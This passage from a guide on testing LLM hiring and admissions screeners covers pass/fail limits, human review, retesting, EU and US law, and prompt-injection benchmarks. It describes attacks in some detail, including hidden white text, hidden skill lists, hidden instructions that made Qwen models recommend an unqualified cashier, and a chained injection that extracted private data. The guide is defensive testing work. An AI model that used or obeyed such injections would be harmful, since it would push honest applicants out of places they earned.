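The screener passes if the whole confidence interval for *s* lies below 5%, and fails if the whole interval lies above it. If the interval includes 5%, the employer needs to test more submissions before it can decide. The screener in the earlier example with 200 borderline submissions, where the interval ran from roughly 6 to 16 points, would fail. A screener would narrowly pass if an attack got none of 60 borderline submissions through.

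The employer should apply this limit to each class of attack separately. If hidden skills succeed 15% of the time and four other classes never succeed, the average success rate is 3%, but applicants will copy the attack that works.

False rejections need a lower percentage limit because honest applicants greatly outnumber cheats. If 3,000 of the 10,000 applicants are honest and suitable, a defence that wrongly rejects 0.5% of them turns away 15 people. To confirm that the rate is below 0.5%, the employer needs to test about 600 suitable submissions and find none wrongly rejected. Nobody has to write attacks for this test, so where data protection law allows, the employer can run past applications through the screener with and without the defence.

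An operator that fills a fixed number of places also needs a limit on displacement, such as one place in 20 beyond the changes that occur when it reruns the pool without attacks. The test pool should contain manipulated submissions at the rate the operator fears, such as 4%.

### Estimating the harm after the test

Once the employer has measured *s*, it can estimate the harm using a range of values for each input. The last column shows how the yearly number of undeserved passes changes when only that input varies and the others stay at their central values.

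| Input | Low | Central | High | Undeserved passes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications a year | 8,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 2.2 to 3.3 |
| Share with manipulation | 0.9% | 1% | 4% | 2.5 to 11 |
| Share of those that are borderline | 10% | 25% | 50% | 1.1 to 5.5 |
| Net success rate | 6% | 11% | 16% | 1.5 to 4 |

The central values give 2.75 undeserved passes a year. The figure is 0.4 with every input at its lowest and 38 with every input at its highest, but all four guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

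The largest source of uncertainty is the share of applications that contain manipulation, so running a hidden-text detector over last year's applications would improve the estimate more than another round of attacks would.

The employer can use the same arithmetic to judge whether a defence is worth having. Suppose a defence would cut the net success rate from 11% to 2% but cause the 15 false rejections. At the central values, it would prevent only about two undeserved passes a year, so the employer should look for a fix that causes fewer false rejections. If the manipulation rate were 4% and half of the manipulation came from borderline applicants, the defence would prevent 18 undeserved passes a year, and the choice would be much closer.

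The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. An interviewer can still discover that an applicant who shouldn't have passed can't do the job, but nobody interviews a suitable applicant whom the defence turned away. An employer may still prefer the stricter screener for jobs where an incompetent person could injure someone.

The estimate covers only attacks like those in the test. If 400 applicants who would otherwise fail learned a new attack from a popular video, and it worked 80% of the time, about 320 of them would get through. The ranges in the table don't account for this, so the operator also needs a plan for detecting new attacks after launch.

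### Choices other than full deployment

A screener that fails to meet one of its limits may still be useful in a smaller role, where it suggests which applications people read first but can't reject anyone. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues, 2026) audits a tool of this kind on a platform for academic vacancies. The tool proposes a reading order for CVs, learns from the committee's judgements on a few of them, and leaves every decision to the committee.

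The audit used 300 invented CVs, half of them relevant. A committee that followed the tool's order would find 95% of the relevant candidates after reading 49% of the pile, compared with 95% of the pile in an arbitrary order. No real committee took part, and the audit did not include manipulated CVs.

A committee may be tempted to save time by reading only the top half of the sorted pile. That in effect rejects everyone in the bottom half, and a manipulated CV that moves into the top half pushes an honest applicant's CV out. Sorting therefore protects applicants only if somebody reads the whole pile. A committee that can't do so should at least read a random sample of the rest.

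If hidden text is the only attack that succeeds, the operator can restrict what applicants send. A web form with plain-text fields stops applicants from hiding text in white type, but they can still enter commands or lies, and having to retype a résumé may put some people off. The operator can also restrict the model's task, as PageUp's product does by leaving the scoring to a fixed formula. Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace* advises employers to give an AI tool access only to what it strictly needs.

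Keeping human screening makes sense if the LLM screener fails badly or there are too few applications to justify testing it. However, the human process might not meet the limits. The human judges in Mu and colleagues' study often disagreed, so an operator with time to spare should also measure how consistent its own staff are.

### Human review as a safeguard

If an operator releases a screener that fails its limits and relies on human review to catch the errors, somebody has to read some of the rejected applications as well as the shortlist, because checking the shortlist can't help applicants who aren't on it. When the shortlist is the top 20 of a ranking, an applicant displaced by a manipulated résumé will probably be 21st or slightly lower, so reading the next 20 applications should find most of the people displaced this way. A faulty defence can push honest applicants much further down,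 and finding them requires reading a random sample of all rejections.

The reviewer may also have to judge a weak candidate whom the model has recommended persuasively. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) tested two versions of the open model Qwen 3 30B, one of which reasons before it answers. Both compared three invented candidates for a data science job and recommended the best-qualified one when no CV contained an attack. Wirth then hid instructions in the CV of the weakest candidate, a business graduate whose only work experience was as a supermarket cashier.

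Both versions then recommended the cashier. The standard version credited this candidate with technical skills that were not in the CV, an error a reader could find by checking. The reasoning version relied mainly on cultural fit, noting that the candidate was a native German speaker and the job was in Germany, and dismissed the best candidate's research as too narrow. When Wirth used more complicated instructions to present particular weaknesses as strengths, the reasoning version followed them, but its recommendation revealed that it was reframing one of the weaknesses.

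Wirth tested one CV and one family of models, and did not measure how often either version behaves this way. No recruiters read the recommendations, so their persuasiveness is Wirth's own judgement. Still, the cultural-fit argument is a useful warning for reviewers who only check the model's facts. They would do better to check the candidate against each of the job's requirements. Here, that would have shown that the cashier lacked the required master's degree or doctorate.

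Reviewers may not disagree with the model when they should. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people in the United States four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two White candidates and two from another ethnic group were similarly qualified, and the fifth candidate was unqualified. Without AI recommendations, participants showed no significant preference for either group. When a simulated AI recommended only one group for a high-status job, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time.

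Distrusting the AI did little to protect participants from its influence. For high-status jobs, when the AI recommended only non-White candidates, even participants who rated its recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates. This matters because recruiters may say they are sceptical of AI. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

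An experiment with professionals found much weaker effects. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan, and about two-thirds of the participants had advice from an AI. Those with advice were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, they followed the advice in 55% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had chosen at random.

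The difference may come from how much reason participants had to disagree with the AI. Wilson and colleagues made the main candidates equally good, so following the AI didn't lead to a worse choice. The professionals saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, and were paid according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. If so, reviewers will catch an obviously unqualified candidate more often than a borderline one, and borderline candidates are the ones for whom a small manipulation changes the decision.

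Neither experiment used manipulated documents. The simulated AI in Wilson and colleagues' study never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the 90% figure does not measure how often people accept an unsuitable candidate on a model's advice. Participants still chose this candidate in 345 of 2,300 trials, or 15%, compared with 60% if they had chosen at random. Reviewers in a hurry therefore make some bad choices even when a model hasn't recommended them.

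*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) calls human oversight weak evidence of safety unless reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. It recommends comparing people who work alone with people who see the AI's prediction, with and without reasons tied to evidence. An operator can adapt this by giving recruiters a mock shortlist that includes manipulated résumés and counting how many of the manipulated ones they reject under each arrangement. The operator can also ask reviewers to record their own view of the visible page before they see the score.

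Overruling the model more often does not always improve hiring. The same review describes a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who apparently made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations got worse hires on average. Reviewers therefore need to know when to overrule the screener. Good reasons include a missing requirement or a skill that appears only in hidden text, but not a vague feeling about the candidate.

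### What should trigger a new test

A test result applies to one configuration of the screener, and operators change configurations often. Some changes need a full retest, but others need very little testing.

| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Model version or reasoning setting | Every clean and attacked copy |
| Prompt or criteria | Every clean and attacked copy |
| Parser or accepted file type | All files through the parser, then the screener if the extracted text has changed |
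| Cut-off | Often nothing, if the operator saved the scores |
| New defence | Every copy, attacks adapted to the defence, and a large set of honest submissions |
| New tactic in real applications | The new attack, with revisions, on the existing base submissions |
| New type of job or language | New base submissions, with every class of attack |

A change to the reasoning setting belongs with the major changes, even if it looks like a minor matter of cost. The gap between GPT-5 Mini's results at high and minimal reasoning was large, though uncertain.

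Changing the cut-off requires few new runs because the operator can use the saved scores to work out which copies would pass. The operator may still need to test extra submissions near the new cut-off, since the old borderline cases may now be clearly weak or strong.

The contract should require the vendor to announce changes, and the operator can check for unannounced ones by running the same few clean submissions every week. The operator should also retest on a fixed schedule, perhaps yearly, because attackers can improve while the screener stays the same.

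### Automated tests and planted submissions

Software developers use regression tests, which rerun automatically after each change, to check whether anything that used to work has broken. A regression test for a screener can use a fixed set of clean and attacked copies of submissions. With 30 base submissions, one clean and five attacked copies of each, and three runs per copy, the test takes 540 runs and costs about $7 at the earlier price of 1.3 cents per run.

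A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year, so the operator should first respond to an alarm by repeating the test on fresh submissions. The test can also come to miss real weaknesses, because engineers will gradually tune the screener to pass a test they know. The operator should therefore add attacks from real applications and keep some attacks secret from the people who maintain the screener.

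The automated test should save scores and rankings as well as pass or fail results. The tool that Mohammadi and colleagues audited used fixed thresholds to turn a probability into four priority levels. When the number of CVs labelled for training rose from 60 to 120, agreement between these levels and the correct ones fell from 0.92 to 0.87, yet the tool ordered the candidates as accurately as before. The model had become more confident, which moved candidates across the thresholds. This does little harm in a tool that only sorts candidates, but in a screener with a fixed cut-off it would change who passes.

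Regression tests don't test the staff. To test the whole process after launch, the operator can plant invented applications, some of them manipulated, and see whether the screener promotes them and whether reviewers notice. Recruiters should know that some applications are planted, but not which ones.

No real applicant must ever lose a place because of a planted application. If the screener scores each application separately, a coordinator can withdraw the planted ones before anyone issues invitations. If it ranks applicants against each other, planted applications change the real applicants' positions, so the coordinator should put them in a copy of the pool or a closed test vacancy. The coordinator should also leave them out of hiring statistics.

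A small number of planted applications can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If reviewers catch all ten, the true rate at which they miss manipulation could still be as high as 26%.

### What to record

A good record lets someone who was not involved repeat the test and understand the decision. It should contain:

- the model version, reasoning setting, temperature, parser version, full prompt, criteria and cut-off;
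- the clean and attacked files themselves, with the text that the parser extracted from each;
- every raw answer and score, including those from attacks that failed;
- the limits, with proof that the operator set them before the test;
- the noise floor, the success rates with their intervals, and the effects on honest applicants;
- the decision, who made it, which weaknesses they accepted and why, and the date of the next test.

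Keeping the files matters because the operator may be unable to recreate them. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the LLM that wrote their 300 CVs had made stronger candidates' CVs longer, so that sorting by length alone put all 75 of the best candidates first. They wanted a similar set without this flaw, but the provider had withdrawn the original model, and they could not reproduce the step that had turned the text into PDFs. They had to use a different model and work from plain text.

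The operator should restrict access to the record because it contains attacks that work. Mintz advises employers to keep such records because they will matter if someone later challenges a hiring decision. A record of a known weakness could also help the challenger, which is a good reason to write down why the operator accepted the weakness.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for AI systems on those it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment and education, as the National Law Review explains, so the duties generally cover recruitment screeners and may cover admissions screeners too. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027.

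A system already in use by that date is subject to these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer that launches a screener now may therefore avoid the duties for a while, but screeners change often, and a new model could well count as a significant change.

The rule most relevant to manipulation, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, protection must include measures against inputs designed to make a model err. A hidden command fits this description well. A hidden list of skills probably does too, though a lawyer could argue that the model makes no error when it accurately reports the file's contents.

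Article 15 requires robustness but does not mention red-teaming. The closest thing to a testing duty for screeners is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires tests before release against metrics and thresholds set in advance, as well as an assessment of reasonably foreseeable misuse. Since applicants are known to hide text in résumés, a company that never tested for this would struggle to argue that it had assessed the foreseeable risks.

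The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing, but only from providers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk (*Article 55*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer's tests of such a model don't cover the parser, prompt and cut-off that an employer adds to it.

Most of these duties fall on the provider under Article 16, as given in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has the lighter duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

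| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Make the system resilient | Monitor it, and suspend use and report if it appears to pose a risk covered by the Act |
| Testing | Test before release against limits set in advance | No separate testing duty in Article 26 |
| Human review | Design the system with the users' likely knowledge and training in mind | Assign people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it |
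| Records | Document the risk management system | Keep the system's logs for at least six months |
| Applicants | No duty to notify them in Articles 9 or 15 | Tell them that the system helps to make decisions about them |

An operator can also be a provider, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* includes any organisation that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. An employer that builds a screener from a rented model and its own prompt may therefore have to meet the provider's duties as well.

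In the United States, state rules on AI in hiring mainly concern discrimination. California regulations that took effect in October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, and make anti-bias testing relevant evidence in discrimination cases. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and requires them to give notice that they use it. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools.

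None of these three rules requires an employer to red-team its screener, but they affect how it should fix the screener. A defence that stops every attack could still break discrimination law if it wrongly rejects more people from one ethnic group than from others.

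## How this testing relates to other AI red-teaming

A screener can refuse harmful requests and pass a bias audit, yet still promote an unqualified applicant who manipulates it. Those results come from different kinds of test, but a vendor may cite them when an operator asks whether applicants can manipulate the screener.

Suppose the model behind the backend engineering screener refuses every harmful request its developer tries. The applicant who doesn't know SQL adds a hidden list of skills that includes it, and the model still replies that the candidate meets every requirement and should be shortlisted. A filter for harmful text wouldn't catch this reply, because the model would write the same thing about a qualified candidate.

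### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces red-teaming from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. In a war game, a red team plays the enemy so that commanders can find the flaws in a plan. Security specialists adapted the idea by attacking an organisation as a criminal would, but with its owner's permission. In penetration testing, which is narrower, they look for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems.

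Microsoft's AI Red Team, founded in 2018, came out of this tradition. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team first worked on conventional security flaws and on inputs designed to fool older machine-learning models.

Two papers from 2022 helped define what "red-teaming" usually means for language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues used one model to write questions for a large chatbot and a classifier to detect offensive replies, and found tens of thousands. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues asked people to provoke harmful answers from models of several sizes, and published 38,961 of the attacks. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, but the other types showed no such trend.

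In both studies the attacker talked to the model directly, and an attack succeeded if the model produced offensive or harmful text. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

Official definitions are broader. The *Generative AI Profile* (2024) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes AI red-teaming as exercises that look for adverse behaviour or outcomes in a model or system, investigate how they could occur, and stress-test the safeguards. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is more specific about what to test. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure, and behaviour in use, including how people and other software act on the output.

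An undeserved place on a shortlist is an adverse outcome, so testing a screening system fits both definitions. But a developer that tests the model alone can also meet NIST's definition, because it covers "a model or system". Under OWASP's approach, the same developer would have covered one of the four areas. An operator told "we red-team our product" should therefore ask which parts the testers attacked.

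### Four other tests of the same screener

| Practice | Target | Attacker | Harm | Measure of success | Result for the applicant without SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for harmful output | The model | A user who wants forbidden content | Dangerous or offensive text | Unsafe requests handled safely, harmless ones not refused | No problem found |
| Injection testing of agents | A model that can use tools | Someone who plants text in a web page, email or file | Stolen data or unwanted actions | Share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | No problem found |
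| Penetration testing | Software, networks and accounts | An intruder | Unauthorised access | Confirmed flaws and their severity | Probably no problem found |
| Bias audit | The hiring tool's decisions | None needed | Unequal treatment of groups | Ratio of selection rates | No problem found |
| Screener testing | Everything from parser to cut-off | An applicant | An undeserved place, often taken from someone else | Difference between clean and attacked copies | Manipulation found |

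When testing for harmful output, OpenAI, for example, judges GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, by how safely it responds to unsafe requests and how rarely it refuses harmless ones. These measures correspond to the operator's limits on attack success and false rejection. But a request to assess a résumé is harmless, so a model that answers it meets this standard even if the assessment is wrong.

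Refusing harmful requests and resisting injections are also separate abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports them separately. Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

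Injection tests of agents come closer to screener testing, because the attacker plants text in material that the model reads. The harm is different, however, because an attacker in hiring wants to corrupt the recommendation itself. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit its ability to open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives agents realistic office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, then checks whether an attacker can steal data, deploy ransomware or manipulate systems without authorisation.

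A screener that only assigns scores can't send anyone's data anywhere, and the hidden list of skills in the SQL case contains no instructions, so an agent test would have nothing to count there.

A penetration tester might notice that the parser extracts invisible text, but would probably not call it a security flaw, since the applicant was allowed to upload the file and didn't gain access to anything. The operator still needs a penetration test because the screener opens files from strangers, and those files could exploit flaws in its software. In one of Microsoft's red-teaming operations, a video-processing service used an outdated component, and a malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal resources. Comparing clean and attacked scores would not reveal this kind of flaw.

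Bias audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, so they can miss manipulation that affects those groups equally. A common measure, used in New York City's audits, divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply and the screener shortlists ten of each, for a ratio of 1. If hidden text then gets three unqualified applicants of each sex shortlisted in place of honest applicants of the same sex, the ratio is still 1, although six of the 20 places have gone to the wrong people.

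A screener could also resist every manipulation and still reject qualified women more often than equally qualified men. Such bias can appear without an attacker, as Microsoft's team showed when it tested an image generator for gender bias. The team wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this work as red-teaming, which shows how broad the term has become.

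### What developers' injection results tell an operator

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives results that OpenAI reported in October 2026. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so indirect injections succeeded hundreds of times as often (about 2.87% compared with 0.01%). The indirect score is the relevant one for an operator of a screening system, because applicants use indirect injection.

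Neither score, even the lower one, clearly applies to the many screeners that paste the résumé into the user's message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* uses "direct injection" to mean a user's own attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and "indirect injection" to mean malicious instructions in material that reaches the model through a tool. A pasted résumé doesn't clearly fit either definition, because someone other than the user wrote it and it didn't arrive through a tool.

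OpenAI's August results for GPT-5.6 show a similar gap. Direct attacks on the Sol version succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while average success rates for indirect attacks ranged from 2.94% to 3.77% across three versions. TechRepublic notes that these rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the probability of a breach in real use.

An employer that receives 100 manipulated résumés a year could not use the 2.87% to predict that about three will succeed, even if the test matched its screener perfectly. The figure measures how well a model resists malicious instructions, not how often it credits a hidden skill, and more than 90% of the manipulated résumés found at hireEZ contained no instructions.

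Anthropic's documents on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, show why an operator should read more than the launch announcement. The announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it did as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported injection test, but also that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also from Anthropic, lists pasted text in user messages among the changes in behaviour that developers may need to address.

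In Indeed's study of résumé labelling, the most robust arrangement put the résumé in the user's message, with tags and warnings around it. Indeed tested only OpenAI models from 2025, so an operator that uses this arrangement with Opus 5.5 should retest it and compare it with at least one other position for the résumé.

A developer's figures can depend more on the test set-up than on the choice of model. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, never succeeded in a coding environment but succeeded between 17.8% and 78.6% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. It also reported that attacks on the later Opus 4.8 in a web browser succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. An operator that rents a model and builds its own screener can't assume that those safeguards are included.

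The success rate also depends on the number of attempts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, describes an injection benchmark that Anthropic developed with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes. It uses 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the rate for 15 would be about 3.0%. The lower figure suggests that some cases are easier than others, as in the jailbreaking studies.

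A published result of zero successful attacks needs the same care as a zero in the operator's own tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones the model will face in use, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%. Browser tasks also have little in common with rating a résumé.

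Developers' results still help decide which models to test first. A model that often follows instructions planted in a web page is a poor choice for a screener. Good results make it more likely that plain commands will fail against the screener.

### What carries over from general practice

By October 2024, Microsoft's team had carried out more than 80 red-teaming operations on over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start from the harm that could result and work back to the attacks that could cause it. For a screener, this means listing the ways an applicant could get an undeserved interview, some of which may not involve the model. If the application form asks for years of experience and the software adds that number to the score, an applicant can type a larger one.

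They also recommend trying simple attacks before sophisticated ones, which often work no better. They cite a study by Apruzzese and colleagues, which examined 100 web pages that might have been designed to evade a phishing detector. The attackers had used easy tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. The copied templates found in real résumés are similarly simple.

The model's limitations can rule out some attacks. Many large models can read base64, an encoding that makes text look like gibberish, but a small model may not be able to. If it can't, testing it with encoded commands wastes time. An operator that later switches to a larger model should add those attacks, because the new model may understand them.

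The strongest case for testing the whole system is an operation in which testers chained several weaknesses. They used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions, planted text that made the model write a script calling those functions, and then ran the script to extract private data. Testing the model alone would have missed the last step. In a screener, the equivalent chain runs from the parser through the model to the cut-off.

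Microsoft's team automates much of its work with PyRIT, a free tool that generates variations of an attack, runs them and scores the answers. Repeated runs let the team estimate how likely a failure is. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that LLMs judge answers well only in simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, and the team relies on human experts in fields such as medicine.

Judging results is easier for screener testers than for other red-teamers, because a script can record whether the attacked copy of an application passed, and nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. Testers still need people to decide which applicants are unqualified and to think of attacks that no tool includes yet.

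Language is another reason to involve people from different backgrounds. The team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Dutch and Spanish. The models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, even though the models were trained in these behaviours only in English. The team doesn't know whether this holds for languages with less training data, and the results don't concern résumés.

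Bullwinkel and colleagues expect the work never to be complete, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in them does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

Security teams therefore try to make attacks not worth attempting. This is difficult for an operator because an applicant can copy a template for free and may gain a great deal from an interview. An announced penalty for confirmed manipulation is one of the few deterrents the operator can add.

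Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output. The developer of an agent can respond by restricting its actions, for example by preventing it from sending email. This standard precaution helps a screener less because the attacker only wants a high score, which the screener must be able to give.

### Whether screener testing is security theatre

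In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) examined recent cases and a large body of research. They concluded that describing red-teaming as a cure for every possible risk comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They also found disagreement about what the term means, how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity, and what part it should play in regulation. They don't reject red-teaming, and think companies may use it effectively in private.

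The complaint about vague meaning applies least to a well-designed screener test. The operator has defined success and set a limit in advance, so someone else can repeat the test and the screener can fail it. A tester who spends an afternoon trying to make a chatbot misbehave and then writes up the interesting answers has no such definition or limit.

But a precise number can also make superficial testing more convincing. If the attack writer tries only feeble commands, the operator can truthfully report no successes in 200 submissions, and the cut-off won't reveal that the attacks were weak. A record of the failed attacks is more useful because a sceptical reader can judge from it how hard the testers tried.

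The objection that red-teaming is not a cure-all applies fully to screening systems. A screener that passes a manipulation test may still choose poor employees or discriminate against a group. Neither its developer's tests for harmful output nor a penetration test rules out these problems. An employer that tells applicants its screener is "red-teamed and safe" is claiming more than any test of manipulation can support.

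*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* criticises current practice for focusing on technical flaws in models, and describes red-teaming as an exercise in critical thinking about whether a proposed solution suits the problem. For a screener, that includes asking whether the organisation should use one at all. A team that is only allowed to measure attack success rates cannot report that the selection criteria are bad, so the operator should ask it to comment on the design too.

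Feffer and Sinha propose a bank of questions to guide future exercises. An operator can put a few questions of this kind to a vendor that advertises red-teaming:

- What outcome counted as a successful attack, and how often did it occur without one?
- Who wrote the attacks, and could they revise them?
- What result would have stopped or delayed the release?

A vendor that can't answer the last question probably never intended the test to affect its decision.

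### Gaming that remains when every injection fails

Even if the parser removes all hidden text and the model ignores every command, applicants will still study the job advertisement, consult other people's successful résumés and ask an LLM to rewrite their own. Such rewriting can work, as Kaneko's rewritten abstracts raised review scores even though they contained nothing hidden and no commands.

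The theory of strategic classification deals with this situation. *Strategic Classification* (2015) uses "gaming" to mean methods that give someone an unintended advantage without being dishonest or breaking the rules. The paper connects gaming to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working well once people make it a target.

The theory treats selection as a game with two moves. First the operator chooses a rule, then each applicant responds to it. In a simple version, an applicant whose honest submission is *x* submits the version *y* that maximises

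*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

where *f*(*y*) is 1 if the submission passes and 0 if it fails, and *c* is the cost of changing *x* into *y*, measured against the value of passing. An applicant who would pass anyway has no reason to change anything. Neither does one who would have to spend more than passing is worth.

*Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) likewise assumes that applicants manipulate only when this turns a rejection into an acceptance. If the cut-off is 65 and rewriting is worth the effort for a gain of up to 10 points, everyone with an honest score from 55 to 64 will rewrite and pass. This is another reason to include many borderline submissions in a test. However, real applicants rarely know their scores, so some will rewrite when they don't need to and others when it can't help them.

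An operator that expects this response can raise the cut-off to 75. If everyone can gain exactly 10 points, only applicants with honest scores of at least 65 will pass, as the operator originally wanted. In experiments on real data, *Strategic Classification* found that rules designed with gaming in mind were more accurate than standard ones even when there was only a little gaming. But the higher cut-off also forces good applicants to polish their résumés, because someone with an honest score of 70 who doesn't will fail.

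A higher cut-off also favours applicants who can inflate their scores more easily. If the new cut-off is 75, an applicant who gains 15 points from a career coach needs an honest score of only 60, while one who can gain just 5 points needs 70. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) examines these differences and whether randomised decisions or noisy information could reduce their effects. But a hiring team would find it hard to explain a deliberately random rejection, and might do better to offer every applicant the same résumé guidance.

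Secrecy is another possible response, and *Strategic Classification* accepts that good selection may sometimes require it. An employer can keep its prompt and scoring scale private, but its job advertisement has to tell applicants what the job requires. Applicants can also practise on a commercial model that resembles the employer's. Secrecy therefore makes gaming harder, but applicants still have an incentive to try.

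Blocking injections doesn't change these incentives, because the applicant is responding to the criteria themselves. The operator can choose criteria that are easier to meet by having the skill than by faking it. Someone who knows SQL can complete a short exercise in a few minutes, while someone who doesn't must learn it or find someone to cheat for them. An applicant who learns SQL to pass has also responded strategically to the criteria, but the employer gets a better candidate.
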